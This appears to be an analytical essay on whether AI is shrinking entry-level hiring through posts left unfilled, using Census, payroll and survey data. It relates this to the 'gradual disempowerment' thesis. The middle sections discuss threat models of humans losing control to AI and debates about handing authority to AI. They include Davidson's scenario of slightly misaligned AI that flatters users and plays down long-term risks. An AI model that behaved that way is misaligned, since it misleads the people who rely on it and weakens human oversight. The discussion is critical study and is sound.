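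The claim that reliance falls before resistance forms is weaker. Turnover limits how fast attrition can reduce staff numbers. In the earlier example, where they fall by 6% a year, halving them takes about eleven years, which is long enough for two or three national elections in most democracies. However, turnover does not limit how fast organisations can grow without hiring.

A firm that hires fewer people may not rely on people any less. If it stops recruiting juniors, it may depend more on its remaining staff, because fewer people know how its systems work. Those staff could ask for more money or threaten to leave, so a fall in junior hiring could come with more bargaining power for senior staff, at least for some years. The firm relies on them less only when it could carry on without them.

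### Total employment and the power of junior staff

One objection is that employers do not seem to need fewer people overall. Total employment in the American payroll records has grown, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. If being needed gives people influence, most workers have not lost any influence so far.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that growth now is compatible with collapse later. They include a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. The early rise makes sense because once machines make part of a product cheaply, the remaining human work limits how much a firm can produce, so that work becomes more valuable. Wages later collapse because too many people compete for the remaining tasks.

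If this reply is right, the theory is compatible with both rising and falling employment. Employment figures therefore cannot refute it, but the fall in junior hiring is not much evidence for it either. Kulveit and colleagues say that research is still needed to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is in danger, so nobody can yet tell how close any country is to one.

Another objection is that junior staff make few important decisions, so a bank that hires 60 fewer analysts has not given an AI control over its lending. But workers of any rank can have influence because they are needed. A single conscript had almost no power, yet states that needed millions of conscripts had to consider what ordinary people wanted. Junior officials also have some discretion over how they apply the law, and a government that replaced them with software would lose that check.

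Most of the posts now disappearing, such as analyst jobs in consultancies, do not enable people to restrain the state as soldiers or police officers can. Losing junior posts matters more for human control if it also leaves too few people with the experience to do senior jobs.

### The falling share of income going to workers

American workers are collectively receiving a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

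The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), so the decline began more than twenty years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists have offered many explanations, including weaker unions, the rise of China and technological change (Hyatt, 2026, *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*).

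Workers' share of income can fall even while their pay rises. If an economy's income grows from 100 to 110 and total pay grows from 50 to 53, the workers' share drops from 50% to about 48%. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) reports this pattern in the second quarter, with a productivity boom raising output faster than wages. AI may have caused some of that boom, but the labour share does not show how much.

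The missing entry-level jobs are too few to explain much of the decline. Young people in the more exposed occupations held less than 6% of all jobs in the payroll records, so their shortfall of about 21 jobs per 100 comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs. Even if every missing job had paid an average wage and nobody who missed out had found other work, the shortfall would have lowered employees' share of national income by only about 0.6 percentage points. The Bureau's measure fell by 0.9 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026 alone.

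That estimate covers only young workers. Firms that grow without hiring workers of any age could have a much larger effect on the labour share, but no one has measured how much of this is due to AI.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share of American GDP had been stable at around 60% for over a century. If the fall since 2000 has reduced workers' influence, much of that loss came before generative AI. If it has not, the labour share is a poor measure of influence. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's own share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These measures would be more informative than the labour share, because income that does not go to workers still mostly goes to people, as profits.

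### Ownership and votes

The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough notes. He argues that even if human labour became worthless, people would still own the companies, land and machines. All income would go to those owners if AI systems earned no wages. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Owners could also use AI to invest their money, so they need not fall behind.

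Davidson accepts that this would concentrate economic power in a small number of people, but he sees little reason why those people should lose control as well. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their owners wanted, the systems could warn the owners about what was happening and help them cooperate with each other. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

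Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about ownership with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state willing to protect it. Someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them cannot rebuild their savings from wages, as a worker can.

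The disagreement matters less to most people than it seems to, because someone who owns little would lose influence whether power ended up with machines or with a few hundred shareholders. The young people whom employers are not hiring own less than almost anyone, and without a first job they have little chance to save. Davidson's objection is good evidence against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it does not show that the people most affected by unfilled vacancies would keep their influence.

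People would also keep the power to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, argues that the main protection against this sort of disempowerment is political. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI businesses grow only if they had a record of being trustworthy.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws, and officials might rely on it to apply them, until few people understand the result well enough to challenge it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes how people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but adds that dependence on AI need not lead to this.

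The British monarchy is an example of formal authority without much power. The government still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how it spends them. However, English kings knew they were losing that power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to remove it. The example therefore also suggests that powerful people fight back when they see their position threatened.

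In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that critics tend to answer a problem in one part of society by assuming that another part will solve it. They say that the state will redistribute money if workers lose economic power, and that democracy or culture will restrain the state if it has less need of its citizens. He considers each answer reasonable alone, but says that the same fall in reliance on people weakens all of these protections at once.

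This is a fair criticism of relying on a single safeguard, but it does not show that the safeguards will fail together. Democratic governments already support many people whose work they do not need, including pensioners, partly because pensioners vote. However, most adults still work, and it is uncertain whether governments would continue this support if most did not.

### Whether people would have time to respond

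Davidson also argues that a slow process is easier to correct than a sudden one. If an AI system or a small group seized power, people might not find out until it was too late to respond. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and people could use much better AI to study it during that time. He suggests that most work on the problem can wait.

Kulveit replies that people will not get this help from a neutral adviser. Companies and governments will build the most capable AI systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals. An AI that faithfully served such an institution might have little reason to restore influence to people the institution no longer needed.

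In his notes, Davidson also tried to make a stronger version of the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies competing for customers. People who hand more control to slightly misaligned AI get ahead of those who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. Accurate warnings remain available, but most people ignore them.

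Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops in which losing influence leads to losing more, but few in which people react by trying to stop the loss. Jedlička thinks it implausible that societies would move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect a technology to do, so they may organise against AI long before it has displaced most of them.

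The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't, and that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. But they treat resistance mainly as something competition will defeat. Past movements have sometimes won rules that bound all competitors equally, such as limits on working hours, so competitors had much less to gain by ignoring the movements' demands.

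Unfilled vacancies are a possible answer to Jedlička, since posts that were never advertised are harder to organise against than a factory closure. Evidence can settle whether people object to such losses.

Leaving a post empty is also easier to reverse than most of the changes Kulveit and colleagues fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. An employer can reopen a post next year if enough people still know how to do the work. Reduced hiring alone is therefore not permanent disempowerment, though it could contribute if the skills disappeared.

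### Drift and deliberate delegation

In November 2026 the heads of the main AI companies argued publicly about a more direct way for people to lose control, which is to give it up deliberately. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once cars drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive less.

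Mills also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning safety-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover terrible. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

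Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by its reporting.

Gradual disempowerment challenges this distinction because it could happen through the delegation of tasks alone. An AI that writes a company's software, screens its job applicants and prepares the figures on which managers base their decisions could disempower people without anyone putting it in charge. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). People at the company still decide what to build, so they have not lost control, but the example shows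 how much work a company can delegate without deciding to give up any authority.

Amodei also said that companies may need to slow or stop deployment where automation threatens severe job disruption. Mass layoffs would probably meet that condition, but a 40% fall in a firm's recruitment might not, because no one there loses a job.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry accept the loss of human control because they believe it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In a lecture at Harvard, which he later published as *The Silent Consensus*, he urged his audience to reject the belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. This belief could help to fulfil itself, because an employer who is sure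 that AI will soon do the work has no reason to train anyone for it.

All these executives work for companies that sell AI, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Their dispute is also about a choice people would make knowingly. Davidson thinks that choice could be right, because trustworthy AI might make better decisions than selfish or poorly informed humans. A government that deliberately gave a decision to AI could first demand evidence that the AI was better at it, and could keep trained people ready to take the decision back, but no one sets either condition when employers stop filling posts.

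## Whether hiring fell or departures rose

The mild view and the disempowerment argument both depend on the premise that young people's employment fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them resigned or lost their jobs. If departures had risen instead, unfilled vacancies would be a minor part of the problem.

The payroll study found that weaker hiring accounts for most of the decline, but it covers only firms that use ADP. Two other studies use official American statistics, which cover far more employers. Both find that young people's employment fell in industries exposed to AI, relative to other industries. One attributes this mainly to weaker hiring, but according to the other, such statistics probably cannot settle the question.

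### Hires in Census Bureau records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Bureau compiles these from records that match employers with their employees, so they include hires and separations as well as total employment in each industry and state. Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure and followed people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth.

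Hiring of these young workers fell immediately after OpenAI released ChatGPT and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, to mid-2025, their employment fell by 12% after statistical adjustments, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Tucker concluded that the fall in hiring was the main cause of the decline in employment. A few sectors make up most of the exposed fifth, but the link between exposure and weaker youth hiring appeared in most sectors.

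Tucker also looked separately at job gains, which come from growing firms, and backfill hires, which replace people who have left. Employers do not report why they hired someone, so the Bureau infers the reason from each firm's growth. If a firm hires ten people and grows by three, seven count as replacements. Both measures show signs of an abrupt drop for young workers, compared with older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT came out.

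We would expect this if growing firms opened fewer posts and other firms did not refill posts when people left. But the fall in backfill hires is weaker evidence than it seems, because employers also have fewer posts to refill when fewer people resign.

The timing is not entirely clear either. Some of Tucker's estimates suggest that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons.

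Tucker tested the interest-rate explanation by estimating how each industry responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy. On average, exposed industries were not especially sensitive to these changes. Monetary policy up to 2023 may still explain as much as a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, or at most 3 percentage points of the 12% decline. Tucker found no evidence that it could explain why hires fell so quickly.

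### Why the hiring rate recovered

By early 2025 the hiring rate for young people in the most exposed industries had largely recovered because fewer of them were employed. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of people employed, so it can recover even if employers hire fewer young people than before.

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people. Each quarter a fifth of them leave or grow too old for the group, and employers hire 200 to replace them. Employers then cut hiring to 176 a quarter and keep it there. The hiring rate immediately drops from 20% to 17.6%. But as the group shrinks, fewer people leave it, and employment eventually settles at 880, where departures equal the 176 hires. The hiring rate is then back at 20%, even though employers hire 24 fewer young people each quarter than before.

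After ten quarters, employment in this example is about 893, or 11% below where it started. A single, permanent 12% cut in hiring would therefore produce a decline about as large as the one Tucker measured.

Meng and Chen recalculated Tucker's measures and found the same difference between numbers and rates. They compared exposed industries with others over the year to March 2025, using the year before ChatGPT's release as the baseline. The number of young people hired had fallen by about 18%, but the hiring rate had fallen by only 6%. The number who left had fallen by about 15%, while the rate of leaving had hardly changed. On these figures, young people were no more likely than before to leave an exposed job, and fewer left because fewer held such jobs.

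### Comparing two ages and two groups of industries

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Meng and Chen combine the comparison between age groups with the one between exposed and other industries in a single figure, a triple difference:

*triple difference = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)*

Each term is the change in the logarithm of employment. Young workers are aged 22 to 24, older workers are aged 35 to 44, and exposed industries are the top fifth on the β measure. A small change in a logarithm is close to the proportional change, so −0.143 is a fall of about 13%.

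In the 21 states with the longest records, the calculation from 2022 to the end of 2025 is (−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069), or −0.178 using unrounded figures. At the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries was therefore about 16% lower than it would have been if exposure had made the same difference to them as to older workers.

Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with the Current Population Survey, in which households report their occupations. In these data, the triple difference stayed close to zero until mid-2025, then averaged −0.127 between July 2025 and September 2026. The number of young people in exposed occupations had barely changed since 2022. The triple difference became negative because young people's employment grew by about 8% in other occupations, while older workers' employment grew by about 9% in the exposed ones.

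The survey result also depends on the weighting. It shrinks to −0.020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when Meng and Chen give small combinations of occupation and state the same weight as large ones. The result from the Census records remains clearly negative with equal weights.

In both sources, the gap is widest for the youngest workers. In the survey, it is −0.129 for workers aged 22 to 25, −0.084 for those aged 26 to 29, and almost zero for those in their early thirties. Weaker entry-level hiring would produce this pattern, but so would dismissing the newest recruits first.

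The survey records the last job of unemployed people, which allows a rough check on dismissals. If employers were dismissing more young people from exposed occupations, unemployment among young people who last worked in them should have risen. Meng and Chen found no such rise relative to the other groups. However, dismissed workers who moved straight into another job or stopped looking for work would not count as unemployed.

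### Two ways to count a hire

The Census Bureau counts hires in two ways. One count includes everyone an employer takes on during a quarter, and the other includes only those still on the payroll when the quarter ends. The Bureau also has two matching counts of separations, one of which leaves out people who joined and left within the same quarter.

Suppose a firm starts a quarter with 100 people. It hires 30 more, 10 of whom leave before the quarter ends, and 25 of the original 100 also leave. The full count gives 30 hires and 35 separations. The quarter-end count gives 20 hires and 25 separations. Either way the firm ends with 95 people, because each of the 10 short jobs adds one hire and one separation to the full count.

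These short jobs do not affect the fall in employment, but they change how much of it appears to come from hiring. The table shows how hires and separations contribute to the recent triple difference of −0.178.

| Contribution to the triple difference | All hires and separations | Quarter-end count |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −0.046 | −0.148 |
| Separations | −0.191 | −0.089 |
| Net effect | −0.237 | −0.237 |
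| Ageing and differences in definition | +0.059 | +0.059 |
| Change in relative employment | −0.178 | −0.178 |

Hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net effect in the full count and more than three-fifths in the quarter-end count. Two researchers could therefore analyze the same records correctly and still disagree about whether hiring fell or departures rose.

The quarter-end count is probably more useful for studying entry-level jobs, because a three-week job seldom leads to training or promotion. But it does not measure how long jobs last. It omits someone who works for twelve weeks, from 4 January to 28 March, but includes someone who works only from 29 March to 5 April.

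Separations contributed somewhat in both comparisons. Young people's rate of leaving exposed jobs rose by about 5% relative to older workers and other industries. The rate hardly moved when Meng and Chen compared young people only with other young people, so part of the relative rise may have come from older workers becoming less willing to leave. The two comparisons start from different years, which may also explain some of the difference. Neither distinguishes resignations from dismissals or expired contracts.

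Employers may not have singled out young people when they cut hiring. Meng and Chen compared hiring of young people in exposed industries with hiring of 35- to 44-year-olds there, again relative to other industries. Hiring of young people fell behind by only about 1% between early 2023 and mid-2025. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 4% behind, which is still within the margin of error.

An equal percentage cut in hiring reduces employment more among the young because new recruits make up a larger share of young staff. If recruits make up 20% of a firm's young staff each quarter but only 5% of its older staff, a 10% cut in hiring reduces the young group's jobs by 2% each quarter and the older group's by 0.5%. Tucker finds that young people's job gains and backfill hires dropped abruptly compared with those of older workers, which is evidence that employers did treat the young differently.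 The two results use different measures of hiring, and neither is conclusive.

### Similar falls after 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen then applied the same division of industries to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years after them, before anyone used large language models at work.

| Change in log employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
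| Young, other | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The three triple differences are almost the same size, so the gap itself cannot be treated as a sign of AI. Their similarity also weakens an assumption behind much of the case for blaming AI, that a fall in demand would hurt beginners and experienced workers in an occupation alike. Ordinary recessions had produced the same division by age. After 2001, young workers in exposed industries did much worse than other young workers, while older workers in those industries did no worse than older workers elsewhere.

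One reason may be that those recessions hit industries that now score highly for AI exposure. The first followed the collapse of internet companies and the second began in finance. As in any slowdown, newcomers would have suffered most.

Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 7% in both earlier periods but rose by about 2% in the recent one, although that rise is within the margin of error. Employment in other industries also grew for both age groups in the recent period. Young people in exposed industries seem to have fared as they would in a recession, although there wasn't one.

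Normal variation is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Meng and Chen calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, excluding the recession, and the middle 95% of the results ran from −0.084 to +0.083. The recent figure of −0.178 is about twice as far from zero as either end of that range, although the periods overlap and so provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests would.

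It is less certain that exposure to AI is what the affected industries have in common. Meng and Chen reassigned the "exposed" label at random 999 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. This happened in about 0.2% of trials when any industry could receive the label, but in about 12% when they shuffled it only among industries in the same broad sector. Something that affected whole sectors, such as a slump in technology, could therefore explain much of the result. But Tucker found the link with exposure across most sectors, which counts against this explanation.

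None of these comparisons rules out a role for AI. Employers may stop recruiting because they expect a recession or because they expect software to do the work, and the employment records would look much the same in either case. Meng and Chen chose the historical comparisons after seeing their main results, and they did not formally test whether the three gaps are equal.

### Contracts and seniority rules

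Research from France supports the view that hiring fell while departures did not rise. According to Meng and Chen's summary, Palladino and colleagues (2026) found that young people in highly exposed jobs were starting fewer permanent contracts, and that fewer of their permanent contracts were ending.

Many young people in France begin on fixed-term contracts. An employer can let such a contract expire without dismissing anyone, and a study of permanent contracts would miss this. Workers are also most likely to leave in their first months, so contract endings would tend to fall after any drop in hiring.

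Swedish law generally requires employers who cut jobs for lack of work to dismiss their most recent hires first. An employer that needed fewer people for any reason would lose mostly young staff, even if AI could do everyone's work equally well. Meng and Chen report that Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), in their study of Swedish employers, treat these rules as an alternative explanation and do not take a larger fall in employment among the young as proof that technology replaced them.

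American unions often negotiate similar seniority rules. In the Census records, the triple difference was −0.227 where union membership was above the median for the industry and state, and −0.163 where it was below. This is consistent with seniority rules protecting existing staff at the expense of newcomers. The pattern was the reverse for robots in Germany, where the fall in young entrants was smaller in more unionised regions.

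The American difference is weak evidence for an effect of unions. The line between more and less unionised industries was a membership rate of only about 5%, and the two groups differ in many other ways. States with "right-to-work" laws, which forbid employers from requiring workers to pay union fees, had almost exactly the same gap as other states.

### What managers described

Official records show how many people an employer hired, but not what managers decided when a post became vacant. Anthropic asked managers about this more directly in 66 interviews at 58 of its business customers. The table combines the counts in Neely's commentary with those in a longer Chinese account, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). A firm can appear in more than one row.

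| What the firm described | Firms out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hired less because of AI | about 39 |
| Hired more because of AI | 10 |
| Cut outsourcing, for example of software, customer service or legal work | 9 |
| Dismissed staff who firmly resisted AI | 5 |
| Eliminated posts through automation and dismissed the people in them | 2 |

Since about a third of the reductions came from posts left empty after resignations, roughly 13 firms shrank or held steady in this way.

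The nine firms that cut outsourcing are an exception, because people probably lost existing work. According to Huxiu, one financial company dropped more than 100 overseas contractors who worked on data and software development. Another firm dismissed an overseas design company because AI was faster, better and cheaper.

At start-ups built around AI, the missing jobs may never have been planned. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many people. By that estimate, a company with 25 employees has avoided creating 75 jobs. But some of these companies could not have afforded 100 employees, and without AI they might not have started at all.

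Managers' accounts have limits beyond the selection of firms. A manager who reports hiring less is comparing the firm's actual recruitment with what they imagine it would otherwise have been, which can't be checked against payroll records. Managers may also be reluctant to describe dismissals to a supplier that intends to publish the results, though Faisal notes that the interviews were anonymous. Anthropic also has an interest in the answers, because it sells a product meant to save labour but would prefer not to be known for causing layoffs.

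Evidence from outside the company also suggests that dismissals are rare, but is less clear about hiring. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reports on an August 2025 New York Fed survey of businesses in its region. Of the service firms that used AI, 1% had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, 12% had hired fewer people and 11% had hired more. About a third had retrained staff.

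In Anthropic's interviews, by contrast, firms that hired less outnumbered those that hired more by about four to one. The New York Fed survey is more than a year older, and many of the firms in it probably used AI only lightly.

Reports from employers elsewhere are closer to Anthropic's findings. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. It adds that some firms that blame layoffs on AI may actually be cutting staff to fund AI investment or to reverse excessive hiring during the pandemic. Neely cites the software company ServiceNow, whose finance chief said in October that greater efficiency let the firm hire fewer people.

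SIEPR also reports that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the following two years, mainly at those that spent the most on AI per person. This may be because growing firms buy more AI. Even if AI caused the growth, these firms could still have hired fewer beginners, or added fewer people than the same growth in output would once have required.

A planned cut in hiring can also fail. One firm in Anthropic's interviews introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. In Neely's account, the firm cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Huxiu describes the cut as a target that depended on existing reviewers doing twice as much work, and the firm had trouble persuading them to do so. Some could finish a review in two minutes, but others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

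The number of jobs at stake depends heavily on how much extra work the existing staff agree to take on. If a firm with 50 reviewers expects its workload to double, it needs no new ones if each reviewer does twice as much, but it has to hire about 17 if each does only 50% more. The firm that decided it could do without junior analysts faced a smaller obstacle, because its executives did not have to persuade anyone else to take on more work.

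## What labour statistics miss when nobody is dismissed

In early December 2026, new weekly claims for unemployment benefit in the United States fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). The unemployment rate was 4%. Such figures are consistent with both a healthy labour market and one in which employers dismiss few people and hire few beginners. Goldman Sachs expects such a "low-hire, low-fire" market to last through 2027, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026).

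The best-known labour statistics cover people who lose jobs, people who look for jobs and employers who advertise jobs, but an unfilled vacancy may involve none of these.

### What each indicator records

The table uses the earlier example of a firm of 1,000 people, where 150 resign or retire each year. It shows three ways the firm can end the year with 60 fewer jobs than it would have had under its old hiring pattern.

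| Indicator | Dismiss 60 people | Leave 60 posts empty | Grow 6% without adding posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises until they find work or stop looking | Rises only if the people not hired have no job and are looking | Same as for empty posts |
| Benefit claims | Up to 60 | None | None |
| Federal layoff notices | Usually none | None | None |
| Announced job cuts | 60, if the firm announces them | 60, if the firm announces a target | None |
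| Posts advertised in the year | 150, as before | 90 instead of 150 | 150 instead of 210 |
| Staff on the payroll | Down 60 | Down 60 | No change |

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force who have no job and are looking for one, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market* (2018). A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and one who stays at university without looking for work is not in the labour force. The rate can fall when people stop looking for work. If 50 of 1,000 young people in the labour force are looking for work, the rate is 5%. If ten of them go back to studying and stop looking, it drops to 40 out of 990, or about 4%, although nobody has found a job.

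*US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that unemployment fell in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. People leaving the labour force could explain this, but so could sampling error, because the jobs and unemployment figures come from separate surveys of employers and households.

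Benefit claims miss even more, because American unemployment benefits go mainly to people who lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. People who resign usually cannot claim, and neither can graduates who have never worked. Claims are more useful for checking whether AI is also causing dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Californian claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

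Federal layoff notices cover only large closures and layoffs. An employer must generally give notice if it closes a unit of 50 or more people, or if it lays off at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the staff there. A firm that dismissed 60 of its 1,000 employees would usually fall below these thresholds, and people who resign or retire do not count towards them.

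Job openings come closer to measuring unfilled vacancies, but the official definition excludes most of them. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, a post is open only if it meets three conditions on the last business day of the month:

- a specific position exists and there is work for it;
- the job could start within 30 days;
- the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

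A post that an employer has decided not to fill fails the third condition, and if software has taken over the work, it also fails the first. Posts open only to internal candidates do not count either. So when a department head retires and everyone below moves up a step, only the junior post at the bottom would count as an opening. If the firm leaves that post empty, the retirement produces no opening.

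The survey records a resignation as a quit and a retirement as an "other separation", and the entry is the same whether or not the employer finds a replacement. It counts contractors under the company that employs them and excludes contractors overseas.

Online job advertisements include job titles, so researchers can separate junior posts from senior ones. But one advertisement may cover several jobs, a remote job may appear in several cities, and employers advertise some jobs they have little intention of filling. Researchers also cannot tell from a fall in advertisements alone whether employers have abandoned posts or postponed them.

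### Why the totals barely move

A fall in entry-level employment can be large for young people and still hardly affect the national total:

*effect on total employment = age group's share of all jobs × exposed share of the group's jobs × fall in exposed jobs*

In the American payroll study, people aged 22 to 25 held less than a tenth of all jobs. 57% of their jobs were in the more exposed occupations, where their employment fell by 11%. This decline could therefore reduce total employment by at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about 0.6%. Young people also gained jobs in less exposed occupations, so the net effect was less than 0.2%.

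The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so a 0.6% loss is about 960,000 jobs, or about 22,000 a month over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. Forecasters were wrong by 96,000 in November 2026 alone, so a loss of this size could continue for years without standing out in the monthly figures. The true national loss is probably smaller, because the payroll sample overrepresents exposed occupations, and a smaller loss would be even harder to notice.

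To find displacement through unfilled vacancies, researchers need to know workers' ages and occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that most official sources either don't collect both or cover too few people. The monthly employer survey and the quarterly employment census count jobs by industry. The Current Population Survey, which produces the unemployment rate, does ask households about age and occupation, but it reaches so few young people in each occupation that the results are very noisy.

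The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is much larger, but it comes out only once a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to check their results. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval ran from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points, so the survey alone could not establish that there was a gap.

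The two sources agree about professional, information and financial services, where AI might be expected to matter most. The gap there was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers were 7.4 points behind in the payroll data but 24.5 points ahead in the survey. Schools, hospitals and government may have hired young people whom other employers turned away, or the payroll firm's clients in these industries may not be typical.

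Some of the disagreement may come from the survey's method. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration before calculating the 2024 results, and advised users to compare percentages rather than totals between years where possible. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without the Bureau's weights, the survey's gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below 13.2. The survey therefore supports a large fall in white-collar industries, but leaves the size of any national fall very uncertain.

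### An early-warning system based on unemployment

In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, set out a way to track AI's effects on jobs before they become obvious. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) describes it as an early-warning system for a possible white-collar jobs bust. The method uses observed exposure, Anthropic's score for how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude.

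Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest exposure scores and the 30% whose occupations score zero. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, unemployment in the exposed group had risen very slightly relative to the other group, by an amount indistinguishable from zero. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was also flat.

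Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in the exposed group's unemployment of roughly one percentage point or more. It would clearly detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which that group's unemployment doubled from 3% to 6%. If the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, the group's unemployment would jump to 43% and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%. The result is good evidence that nothing like either has happened.

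The method reveals much less about unfilled vacancies. Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of the jobs in the exposed group and that 11% of those jobs disappear. If everyone who would have held those jobs were unemployed and counted in the group, its unemployment rate would rise by about 1.1 points, which is barely detectable. But the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so people looking for a first job would not be counted in the group. Others would have found different work or stayed in education. The actual rise would probably be well below one point, so the method could miss a fall in entry-level employment as large as the one in the payroll records.

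Massenkoff and McCrory recognised this problem and added a measure of hiring. Because the survey covers the same people in consecutive months, they could count how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month, and in which occupations. Starts in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% of young workers a month, while starts in exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024. Relative to unexposed jobs, the rate at which young people started exposed jobs averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such fall for workers over 25.

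The 14% figure only just reaches statistical significance. People also make mistakes when they report changing jobs, and someone who did not start an exposed job may have stayed in their existing one. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts on 8 March because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped. The result is weak evidence by itself, but it points in the same direction as the payroll study, which uses a different data source.

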